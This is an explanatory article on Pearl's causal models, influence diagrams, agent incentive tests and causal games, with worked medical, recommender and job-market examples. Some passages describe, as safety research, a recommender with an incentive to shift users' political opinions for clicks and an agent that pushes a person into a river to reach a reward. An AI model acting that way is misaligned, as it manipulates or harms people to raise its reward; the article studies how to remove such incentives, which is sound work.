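# Pearl's causal models extended to one or more decision-making agents

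## Pearl's causal models and the game theory they will be joined to

A structural causal model describes mathematically how the parts of a system affect one another, in enough detail to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the basic elements in the mid-1990s by combining equation models from economics and social science, the statistics of controlled experiments, and graphs for reasoning about probability. Epidemiologists and statisticians have since widely adopted the models for questions such as whether a drug works.

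Game theory, which developed separately, studies decision-makers whose results depend on one another's choices. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, point out that its models typically leave causal ideas implicit. Pearl's models make causal ideas explicit but contain no decision-makers, because every variable follows a fixed function or distribution. Joining the two lets us ask how a new price or rule would affect a system containing agents who will react to it.

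### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what seeing one thing implies about another, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. The second, intervention, concerns the effects of acting, such as whether an aspirin will cure this headache. The highest, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether the headache would have gone without the aspirin. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that a model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher ones. For example, we cannot tell from sales records alone what will happen if a shop doubles its prices, because customers may behave differently at the new prices.

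For association, a joint probability distribution over the variables is enough. A Bayesian network stores one compactly. It consists of a graph whose arrows never form a loop and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

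The arrows do not necessarily represent causation. In a model with only a disease and a symptom, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well.

Predicting the effects of an intervention requires a causal Bayesian network, in which arrows run from cause to effect and every variable not intervened on keeps its conditional probability table. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates this with toy data on two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Knocking out gene A therefore reduces the trait and knocking out gene B has no effect on it, but no statistic of the original data distinguishes the two cases.

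Counterfactuals need the structural causal model (SCM) itself. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four components, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U, the exogenous variables, which are background sources of randomness that the model does not explain;
- V, the endogenous variables, which it does explain;
- F, one function for each endogenous variable, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), which computes its value from its parents and its exogenous terms;
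- P(U), a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

The left-pointing arrow denotes an assignment rather than an equality. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of a symptom y that depends on a disease x through y = βx + u. Algebra allows this to be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which suggests that the symptom causes the disease. Writing it as the assignment y ← βx + u makes clear that the disease causes the symptom.

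All the randomness in an SCM comes from the exogenous variables, U. A setting assigns one value to each exogenous variable, and the functions determine everything else. The probability of an event is the total probability of the settings that lead to it. Hammond and colleagues also assume that each endogenous variable has exactly one exogenous variable of its own, independent of all the other exogenous variables, which makes the model *Markovian*.

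### A worked example

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented population of patients. A quarter of them have a natural resistance to a disease (R = 1). Hypertension (Z = 1) appears in 95% of resistant patients and in nobody else. Doctors give a drug (X = 1) to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. Survival (Y = 1) depends on both the drug and resistance: with the drug, resistant patients all survive and the others all die, while without it 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. In functions:

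- Z ← 1 if R = 1 and U_Z = 1, otherwise 0
- X ← 1 if Z = U_X, otherwise 0
- Y ← R if X = 1; U_Y if X = 0 and R = 1; 1 − U_Y if X = 0 and R = 0

The probability of being 1 is 0.25 for R, 0.95 for U_Z, 0.9 for U_X and 0.7 for U_Y. In the original version, resistance is an exogenous variable. Making it an endogenous variable with its own background term leaves the numbers unchanged and makes the model Markovian.

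An observer of this population would see that about 29% of patients take the drug and 21.5% take it and survive, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.215/0.29 = 0.741. The survival rate among patients who do not take it is 0.320, so the drug looks very effective.

If a health official gives the drug to everybody, Pearl writes this as do(X = 1). To compute its effect, we replace the function for X with the constant 1 and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Only resistant patients then survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. Withholding the drug from everybody gives 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40, so giving it to everybody lowers survival by 15 percentage points. The observer went wrong because doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with hypertension, all of whom are resistant. Seeing that a patient took the drug is therefore evidence of resistance, but that evidence disappears when everybody is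 made to take it.

One counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved a patient who went without it and died. Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps.

1. *Abduction*: update the probabilities of the background in light of what happened. Resistant patients who go untreated and die make up 0.25 × 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.0105 of the population, and non-resistant ones 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.4725. The chance that this patient was resistant falls from 0.25 to 0.0105/0.483, or about 0.022.
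2. *Action*: replace the function for X with X ← 1.
3. *Prediction*: run the altered model with the updated probabilities. A treated patient survives only if resistant, so the answer is about 2.2%.

The same steps give 10.8% for a patient who went without the drug and lived, so about nine in ten of these survivors would have died if they had taken it. The doctors in this population choose rather well, which neither the raw survival rates nor the experiment on everybody would show.

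No experiment can check the 2.2% directly, because nobody can treat a dead patient again. Bareinboim and colleagues give a second, smaller example, in which two models agree on every observation and experiment but disagree on a counterfactual. Both models use two fair coin tosses, U₁ and U₂, and the first decides treatment. In one model, survival equals U₂. In the other, survival equals U₂ for treated patients and 1 − U₂ for untreated ones. Under both models, half the patients survive, treated or not, whether treatment is merely observed or set by experiment. Yet for a patient who took the treatment and died, the first model implies certain death without it and the second implies certain survival. Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that such gaps are the normal case. The models whose lower-level facts settle all the higher-level ones form a set of measure zero, so a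 model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Deriving counterfactuals about agents therefore requires assumptions about the functions that data and experiments cannot supply.

### Hard and soft interventions

Setting X to 1 for everybody is a hard intervention, which fixes a variable's value and cuts every arrow into it. A soft intervention replaces the variable's distribution with another, which may still depend on the old parents. Suppose the official tells doctors to treat exactly the patients with hypertension. Treatment still depends on Z, but by a new rule, and survival is 47.1%. This is higher than the 44.2% under the doctors' existing habits and higher than survival under either blanket policy.

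Hammond and colleagues cover both kinds with one formula. If I(y | pa*) is the new distribution for each variable Y that someone intervenes on, where the new parents pa* may differ from the old ones, then

P_I(v) = ∏ I(y | pa*) × ∏ P(v | pa),

with the first product over the altered variables and the second over the rest. A hard intervention is the special case in which I puts all its probability on one value.

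Definitions of hard and soft interventions vary slightly. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines call an intervention hard if it removes the existing arrows into the variable and soft if it keeps them. A drug trial that assigns treatment by coin flip is hard by their definition, because only the coin determines who gets the treatment. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition it is soft, because it replaces one distribution with another. Eberhardt and Scheines' example of a soft intervention is raising people's income by $10,000 a year. Income still depends on education and family background afterwards, so any confounding from those sources remains. Randomly assigning people's entire incomes would remove it, but would be enormously expensive and leave some subjects with too little to live on.

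### Reading independence off a graph

Some facts about a model follow from its arrows alone. *D-separation* is the tool for finding them, and several graphical tests for agents depend on it.

The patient example has the graph R → Z → X → Y, with a further arrow R → Y. A path is any route along the arrows, ignoring their direction. A set of variables S blocks a path in either of two ways:

- the path passes through a member of S in a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), with B the member of S;
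- the path passes through a collider (A → B ← C), and neither B nor any descendant of B is in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution that fits the graph. If S leaves some path open, they are dependent given S in at least one such distribution.

Conditioning on a collider can make independent variables dependent. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently. Once a witness reports that at least one landed tails, learning that the first landed heads shows that the second landed tails. The same effect appears among the patients. The drug and resistance are independent given hypertension, because Z blocks the chain R → Z → X, and Y, a collider, blocks the other path, X → Y ← R, as long as it is not conditioned on. Among patients without hypertension, 1.6% are therefore resistant whether or not they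 took the drug. Among the survivors in that group, however, 100% of those who took the drug are resistant, against 3.7% of those who did not, because conditioning on Y opens the second path.

### The assumption of independent mechanisms

Each calculation of an intervention above assumed that the functions for hypertension and survival stayed the same when the official forced the drug on everybody. Pearl calls functions with this property autonomous. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the general principle that changing one mechanism P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ) changes none of the others, and traces early work on it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo. The variables may depend heavily on each other, as long as a person can alter the mechanism that produces one of them without altering the other mechanisms.

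This is often reasonable for drugs and blood pressure, but much less so when one of the mechanisms is somebody's choice. A small game illustrates why.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

Game theory gives each agent a utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent is assumed to maximise expected utility, the average weighted by probability. Consider two firms, A and B, that each decide whether to join a shared project or work alone. The payoffs, A's first, are:

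| | B joins | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks B will join with probability q, A's expected utility is 4q from joining and 3 from working alone. An agent's *best response* is any strategy with the highest expected utility given what the others do. A's best response is to join if q is above 3/4 and to work alone if q is below 3/4. If q is exactly 3/4, both are best responses.

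A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. This game has three: both firms join, both work alone, or each joins with probability 3/4. All three satisfy the definition, so a question about what the firms will do can have several correct answers.

Suppose both firms are joining, and then a new customer raises A's payoff for working alone from 3 to 5. In Pearl's terms, this changes only the mechanism that produces A's payoff. If all other mechanisms are held in place, both firms go on joining and earn 4 each. But if the firms hear of the change before they choose, A does better alone whatever B does, so B's best response is to work alone too. In the only equilibrium left, A earns 5 and B earns 3. B has changed its behaviour although the mechanism that produces its payoff is the same. The shop's customers are in the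 same position when the price doubles.

The assumption of independent mechanisms can hold for a single agent with one clear best option, if we treat the payoff as an ordinary variable and the agent's behaviour as a fixed function of it. With two firms, A's strategy depends on B's and B's on A's, which creates a loop. The original payoffs then allow three solutions, whereas an SCM without loops has exactly one for each setting. Hammond and colleagues conclude that game-theoretic models break the assumption. They keep the rest of Pearl's apparatus and add the strategies to the graph as *mechanism variables*, with arrows from whatever the agents take into account when choosing them.

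## One agent: adding decisions and goals to a causal model

With only one agent, nobody else can change strategy in response, so the loop between the two firms' strategies disappears. The model still needs a variable with no function, whose values the agent chooses, and a variable for what the agent wants. Decision analysts drew diagrams with both kinds of variable for about twenty years before anyone gave the arrows a causal meaning.

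### From influence diagrams to causal ones

Influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s and, according to *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), replaced the more awkward decision trees. In *Influence Diagrams* (1981, reprinted 2005), Howard and Matheson wanted a description of a decision problem that a computer could process and an untrained person could read. Ovals represent chance variables, squares decisions, and a diamond the decision-maker's utility. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the variable at its tail when deciding. An arrow into a chance variable means only that its probabilities depend on the variable at the tail, as in a Bayesian network.

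A decision can affect an outcome without changing its probability. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) gives the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is 1/2 whether the bet is on heads or tails, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning. But on any particular toss, switching the bet would change whether it wins.

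Heckerman and Shachter therefore define causes by what a decision can change. A set of variables C causes x if the decisions can affect x, but cannot affect it as long as C takes the same values, and no smaller subset of C has this property. The causes of x therefore depend on which decisions are available. If the only decision is whether to smoke, smoking alone is the cause of lung cancer. If a therapy that alters genes is also available, the causes are smoking and genotype together. A *causal influence diagram*, in their sense, is an influence diagram in which decisions affect each variable only through its parents.

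They also show how to get counterfactuals from such a diagram, using a form they credit to Howard. They put all the uncertainty about how smoking affects cancer into a new variable with four values: the person gets cancer in any case, in no case, only if they smoke, or only if they don't. This variable and the decision to smoke together determine whether the person gets cancer. This form requires estimating more probabilities, since a variable with r values whose parents have q combinations of values needs a new variable with r^q values. In a second paper, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), they conclude that this form can express as much as Pearl's structural equations.

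Heckerman and Shachter's definition puts no causal constraint on variables that the decision cannot affect. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show why this matters. Suppose Y affects X, and an agent observes X before deciding. If we reverse the arrow between Y and X, every policy still produces the same probabilities, and the diagram still counts as causal under the definition. But intervening on Y changes the agent's decision only if the arrow runs from Y to X.

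Everitt and colleagues credit the statistician Philip Dawid with the first version of the model they use, the 2002 "functional influence diagram", which has functions instead of probability tables. Dawid does not think causal inference generally needs these functions. Dawid (2014) prefers a decision-theoretic approach that adds very little to ordinary statistics and avoids deterministic functions, which he finds harder to understand and work with. His preference has some merit because neither data nor experiments can determine the functions. Everitt and colleagues still need the functions because two of their definitions concern what would have happened in a particular setting.

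### The structural causal influence model

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) has four components, ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

- G, a graph without loops, whose variables are decisions D, utilities U and structure variables X, with no arrows out of the utilities;
- E, one exogenous variable for each variable in the graph (the letter U now stands for utility);
- F, one function for each variable except the decisions;
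- P, a probability distribution that makes the exogenous variables independent.

The only gap is the missing function for each decision. Everitt and colleagues restrict themselves to a single decision, for which a policy is a function π that computes D from the agent's observations and D's own exogenous variable. The exogenous variable allows the agent to randomise. Adding π to the other functions gives

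M_π = ⟨E, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩,

where V is the set of all the variables in the graph. This is an ordinary SCM, so all of Pearl's procedures for interventions and counterfactuals apply to it. An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected sum of the utility variables.

Arrows into a decision also have a different meaning from other arrows, because a decision has no function until the agent chooses one. An arrow into an ordinary variable means that the variable's function takes the parent as an input, so the parent can influence it. An arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows only what the agent can take into account, and the agent may ignore it. Once the agent has chosen a policy, the observations that the policy uses become ordinary causes of the decision. Before then, we can add or remove an information link without rewriting any function in the model, which makes it easy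 to ask how much an observation is worth to the agent.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user in order to get clicks. The user's original opinion O₀ influences a model M of the user, which the system uses to choose the posts D. The posts and the original opinion produce a later opinion O, and the posts and the later opinion determine the clicks U. The graph contains the chain O₀ → M → D → O → U, plus the arrows O₀ → O and D → U.

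Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that 30% of users already like politics (O₀ = 1) and the rest are indifferent to it (O₀ = 0), and that the functions are:

- M ← O₀
- O ← 1 if O₀ = 1, or if D = political and E_O = 1; otherwise 0
- U ← 4 if D = apolitical; 8 if D = political and O = 1; 2 if D = political and O = 0

Let E_O be 1 with probability 0.5, so that half of the indifferent users who see political posts come to like politics. Users who already like politics click 8 times on political posts and 4 times on apolitical ones. Indifferent users average 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 clicks on political posts and 4 on apolitical ones. The optimal policy is therefore to show everybody political posts, which averages 5.9 clicks per user, compared with 5.2 for matching posts to users' existing tastes. Under the optimal policy, the share of users who like politics rises from 30% to 65%,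 although the system gets no utility from opinions as such.

Once this policy determines D, we can ask Pearl's questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Setting D to apolitical for everybody gives 4 clicks each and leaves the share at 30%. For a counterfactual, we can consider an indifferent user who saw political posts and clicked 8 times, which implies that E_O = 1. With apolitical posts, the same user would have remained indifferent and clicked 4 times.

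### Value of information

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. We measure this by comparing the best the agent can do with and without an information link from the variable to the decision. The comparison makes sense only for variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the new link would create a loop.

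With the numbers above, the model of the user adds no clicks, because the system gets 5.9 clicks by showing everybody political posts, which it can do without any information. Suppose instead that political posts win over only a fifth of indifferent users. These users would average 3.2 clicks on political posts, so the system does better by showing them apolitical ones, and it gets 5.2 clicks overall. Without M, it cannot tell users apart, and its best option is to show everybody political posts, which gets 4.64 clicks. The model of the user therefore adds 0.56 clicks.

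The graphical test uses d-separation. A graph allows a variable X to have value of information if and only if the decision and the agent's other observations do not d-separate X from the utilities that the decision affects. If they do, learning X does not change the probabilities of those utilities under any action, so the best action stays the same. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, give the example of a man who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has come. An open path runs from the forecast through the weather to the greenness of the grass, but none runs from the newspaper.

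A test like this is *sound* if any variable that fails it lacks the incentive in every model with that graph, and *complete* if, for every variable that passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. If a test is both, no other sound test based only on the graph can rule out more. Researchers had known since the late 1990s that the test for value of information is sound. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof that it is complete. This result does not follow from the completeness of d-separation, because an open path guarantees only that X and the utility are dependent in some model, and that dependence need not affect the choice of action. For example, when political posts win over half of the indifferent users, clicks depend heavily on M, but the best choice of posts does not depend on it.

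### Response incentives

An agent may also react to things it never observes. A policy *responds* to X if, in some setting, intervening on X changes the decision while the policy stays fixed. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

To test for a response incentive on X, we first delete the information links from all observations that fail the test for value of information. The graph allows the incentive if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains. An agent loses nothing by ignoring useless observations, so at least one optimal policy does not respond to anything that reaches the decision only through them. If a path remains, Everitt and colleagues show how to choose functions so that it carries information every optimal policy must use.

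Their hypothetical example of a university that predicts applicants' grades shows how a response incentive differs from value of information. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the quality of their education and so their grades. Gender has no effect on any of these. The predictor's inputs are gender and high school. We delete the link from gender, which is useless for the prediction, but the path from race through high school remains. There can therefore be a response incentive on race, even though knowing an applicant's race would not improve the prediction, because the school already provides all the relevant information. If the school is hidden, the predictor can no longer respond to race, but would benefit from knowing it.

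Response incentives are relevant to *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that changing a person's race or gender would not have changed the decision about them. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Whether a response incentive is bad depends on the variable. For example, designers would usually want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button.

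### Instrumental control incentives

We can also ask which variables an agent has reason to influence. An older idea, *value of control*, concerns whether the agent would benefit from being able to set a variable however it liked. This includes variables it can't affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it can't bring it about. Similarly, the recommender could benefit from choosing users' original opinions, but no post can change those.

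An *instrumental control incentive* exists only for variables that the agent can actually influence. Its definition relies on a *nested counterfactual*, in which one hypothetical supplies a value for another. Let O_d be the opinion a user would have had after seeing posts d. Then U_{O_d} is the number of clicks if the user saw the posts that the policy actually selects but had the opinion O_d. In general, given some observations pa_D, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

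𝔼_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ 𝔼_π*[U | pa_D].

In the version where political posts persuade half of indifferent users, the optimal policy shows an indifferent user political posts, and the expected number of clicks is 5. If the posts stayed political but the user's opinion were what apolitical posts would have left it, the user would click only twice. The system therefore gains 3 expected clicks by changing the user's opinion. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes the definition in another way. The agent gets two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on X if the first copy affects utility.

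A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility, D ⇢ X ⇢ U. X may also be the utility at the end of the path. The test is sound because an incentive requires both halves of the path. If no directed path leads from D to X, the decision cannot alter X, so X_d equals X. If no directed path leads from X to a utility, altering X cannot alter utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

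To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues construct a model for any graph that has such a path. Every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path after D copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. The only optimal decision is then D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, the copying would make the utility 0, so the incentive exists.

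In the recommender's graph, only the later opinion and the clicks pass this test. But that shows only that an incentive on opinion is possible. The two versions of the example share a graph and differ in a single probability, yet they have opposite incentives:

| | Political posts win over half of indifferent users | Political posts win over a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Political posts for everybody | Posts that match existing tastes |
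| Value of information of M | 0 | 0.56 clicks |
| Response incentive on original opinion | No | Yes |
| Instrumental control incentive on later opinion | Yes | No |

In the second version, only users who already like politics see political posts, and their opinion would be the same whichever posts they saw. The others see apolitical posts, which earn 4 clicks whatever their opinion. The path from posts through opinion to clicks still exists, but the optimal policy doesn't use it. The optimal policy changes at the point where political posts would get a third of indifferent users to like politics. This threshold can't be found from the arrows alone.

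Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot compare the strength of incentives and require knowledge of the causal graph. They argue that designers often know much of the graph because they chose the system's objective and inputs. The tests are most useful for ruling out incentives, because if the graph lacks the required path, the incentive cannot exist whatever numbers the model uses. Even then, the agent may change the variable as a side effect. Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies. If two variables tend to move together, an incentive to control one can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other.

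### Removing an incentive with path-specific objectives

If a path creates an unwanted incentive, a designer can change the objective so that it no longer depends on that path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the recommender's reward. The predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts on opinion, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on posts offered one at a time.

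Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A *path-specific objective* evaluates each action a as if the delicate variables Z had developed as they would under some default action ā. Apart from a constant, the agent maximises U_{Z_ā, a}, the utility of taking action a with Z at its default values. The objective therefore excludes any effect the action has on utility through Z, although the action can still influence Z in the environment.

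Suppose apolitical posts are the default in the first version of the recommender. An indifferent user's opinion then counts as unchanged, so political posts score 2 and apolitical posts score 4. The system shows political posts only to users who already like them. Average clicks fall from 5.9 to 5.2, and the share of users who like politics stays at 30%.

Farquhar and colleagues also test an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person as still standing there after a push, so it sees no value in the short path and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path, because it still responds to the delicate variable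 (whether the person is in the way) but has no reason to change it.

Their second experiment simulated a population of recommender systems with ten types of users and ten types of articles, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and they caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

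The objective is also hard to estimate because, over more than one time step, experiments cannot identify the effects it depends on. The action may change an intermediate variable that affects utility both directly and through the delicate variables. The calculation must then use that variable's new value for its direct effect on utility and its default value for its effect on the delicate variables. The variable never takes both values in an actual run, so a designer has to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions about the functions.

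### More than one decision

Most agents make a series of decisions. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes two ways to apply the single-decision tests to them. One is to fix the decision rules for all but one decision, as Farquhar and colleagues do when they assume a policy for the agent's future actions. The other is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. With the second, we can no longer tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to.

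The same group has a sound and complete test for value of information that handles several decisions directly. It applies to a single agent with *sufficient recall*, meaning roughly that the agent remembers earlier information that matters to its later decisions.

Policies for several agents can't be chosen as a single decision, because the agents may want different things. Holding all but one agent's policy fixed is possible but often unrealistic. An extra observation never lowers the expected utility a single agent can achieve, because the agent can always ignore it. But an adversary who knows that the agent has the information may behave more cautiously, and the agent can end up worse off.

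## Several agents: causal games and the dependencies between strategies

An influence diagram can represent several agents if we assign each decision and each utility to one of them. Koller and Milch developed this idea in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003) to solve games too large for the usual representation, a tree that branches at every move. The arrows in their diagrams did not have to be causal, but Hammond and colleagues later gave them a causal meaning.

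### Multi-agent influence diagrams

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has three components:

- N, a set of agents;
- G, a graph without loops, whose variables are chance variables X and, for each agent i, decisions Dⁱ and utilities Uⁱ, with no arrows out of the utilities;
- θ, a conditional probability table for every variable except the decisions.

Arrows into a decision are information links, as with one agent. A decision rule π_D(d | pa_D) gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. An agent's policy consists of all its decision rules, and a policy profile π consists of all the agents' policies. A policy profile supplies the missing tables, so the probability of any combination of values is

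P^π(v) = ∏ P(v | pa_V) × ∏ π_D(d | pa_D),

with the first product over the chance and utility variables and the second over the decisions. This is an ordinary Bayesian network. Agent i's expected utility is the expected sum of the variables in Uⁱ, and the strategies in a Nash equilibrium are now the agents' policies.

### The job-market game

Hammond and colleagues' main example is a hiring game. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, describes it as a variation on a model by the economist Michael Spence. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each. The worker knows their own temperament and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then sees whether the worker went, but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer them a job.

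A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm's payoffs are:

| | Hire | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-working** | 3 | −1 |
| **Lazy** | −2 | 0 |

University does nothing to make a worker more useful to the firm. It matters only as a possible sign of temperament.

In the MAID, T is temperament, D₁ and U₁ are the worker's decision and utility, and D₂ and U₂ are the firm's. Arrows run from T to D₁, U₁ and U₂, from D₁ to D₂ and U₁, and from D₂ to both utilities. There is no arrow from T to D₂, because the firm cannot see temperament. Some conclusions follow from this graph whatever policies the worker and firm use. For example, D₁ d-separates T from D₂, so if we know whether someone went to university, learning that they got the job gives us no more information about their temperament.

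To find the equilibria, we start with each side's best responses. Suppose the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability r. Hiring earns it 3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2 on average, and rejecting earns it −r. It therefore hires if r is above 1/3, rejects if r is below 1/3, and is indifferent if r is 1/3.

Let x be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and y the probability that it hires a non-graduate. Going to university raises the worker's expected benefit from employment by 5(x − y). Hard-working workers therefore want to go if x − y is above 1/5, and lazy ones if it is above 2/5. There are three families of equilibria:

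- **Nobody goes to university.** Half of non-graduates are then hard-working, so the firm hires them all (y = 1). University cannot improve on that, whatever the firm would do with a graduate, so x can be anything from 0 to 1. The worker's expected utility is 5.
- **Half of hard-working workers go, and no lazy ones.** Every graduate is hard-working, so x = 1. Hard-working workers are willing to randomise only if x − y = 1/5, so y = 4/5. The firm is willing to randomise only if a third of non-graduates are hard-working, which requires exactly half of the hard-working workers to stay away. The worker's expected utility is 4.
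- **Everybody goes.** Half of graduates are hard-working, so x = 1. Lazy workers go only if y is at most 3/5. The firm never meets a non-graduate, so it loses nothing by using any such y. The worker's expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 7/2.

No other combination works. Lazy workers go to university only if all hard-working ones do, because attending lowers their payoff more. If all the hard-working workers went and some lazy ones stayed away, every non-graduate would be lazy and at least half of graduates would be hard-working. The firm would then hire only graduates, and the remaining lazy workers would want to go too.

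The firm's expected utility is 1/2 in each of these equilibria. When some hard-working workers go to university, for instance, a quarter of applicants are graduates, who give the firm a utility of 3 each, and the other three quarters give it −1/3 each on average. Workers therefore give up some utility to attend university in this game without making the firm any better off.

### From influence diagrams to causal games

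All the arrows in the job-market graph are causal, but a MAID, like a Bayesian network, does not require this.

A *causal game* is a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents choose. A *structural causal game* adds an exogenous variable for each of the original variables, and gives each original variable except the decisions a function instead of a probability table. If the agents choose deterministic rules, which may take the decisions' exogenous variables as inputs, the result is an SCM. In the job-market game, the exogenous variable for temperament could be a fair coin flip, and the payoffs are already functions.

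These definitions complete a grid of nine models:

| | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Association** | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| **Intervention** | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| **Counterfactuals** | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

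Each model is a special case of the one above it and of any model to its right. Whatever we prove about MAIDs therefore also holds for causal games and structural causal games. The top row does not fit the first level exactly, because agents set their decisions from outside, much as an intervention does, so Hammond and colleagues place MAIDs between the first two levels.

In *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) also use the name "causal game", but for a game in which actions have consequences through a causal model that none of the players knows. The players start with beliefs about the model and update them.

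### Mechanism variables

The job-market graph so far does not show that the firm's hiring rule depends on the worker's behaviour, or that both depend on how common hard-working people are. Game theorists usually leave such dependencies to the procedure that solves the game. Hammond and colleagues add them to the graph and call the resulting graph *mechanised*.

Every variable gets one new parent, its mechanism variable. For a decision, this is a decision rule variable Π, whose value is the whole decision rule. For any other variable, it is a parameter variable Θ, whose value is the probability table. In the job-market game, the five mechanism variables are:

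- Θ_T, the proportion of hard-working workers;
- Θ₁ and Θ₂, the payoffs of the worker and the firm;
- Π₁, the worker's rule for going to university;
- Π₂, the firm's rule for hiring.

We can picture the graph as two layers. The lower layer is the original MAID, and the upper layer contains the mechanism variables, each with an arrow down to its own variable. Arrows within the upper layer show what each agent takes into account when choosing a rule. If both sides play best responses, Π₁ has arrows from Θ_T, Θ₁ and Π₂, while Π₂ has arrows from Θ_T, Θ₂ and Π₁. The worker's payoffs have no arrow to the firm's rule, because the firm doesn't need them if it knows how the worker behaves. Dawid had earlier drawn diagrams with such extra parents but did not study the dependencies between them.

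The upper layer contains a loop, Π₁ → Π₂ → Π₁. The events still happen in order, since the worker has a temperament, then chooses whether to study, then applies. Only the choice of rules is circular, because the best hiring rule depends on who goes to university, and who goes depends on the hiring rule. If no rule depended on any other mechanism, the upper layer would have no arrows, and we would return to Pearl's assumption that mechanisms are independent.

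Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the values of all the parameter variables. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that ordinary MAIDs cannot in general represent agents who disagree about which game they are playing.

### Rationality relations and sets of outcomes

A parameter variable simply has a fixed value. A decision rule variable needs an assumption about how the agent chooses, which Hammond and colleagues call a *rationality relation*. For each combination of values of the parents of Π_D, the relation r_D lists the decision rules that the agent might choose, and the list always contains at least one. For best responses, the relation is

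π_D ∈ r_D if and only if π_D maximises 𝔼[sum of Uⁱ], with all other mechanisms held fixed.

It has to be a relation instead of a function because agents can be indifferent. When half of the hard-working workers go to university, each of them gets 4 whether they go or not, so any probability of going is a best response. The probability has to be 1/2 only because the firm would stop randomising at any other value.

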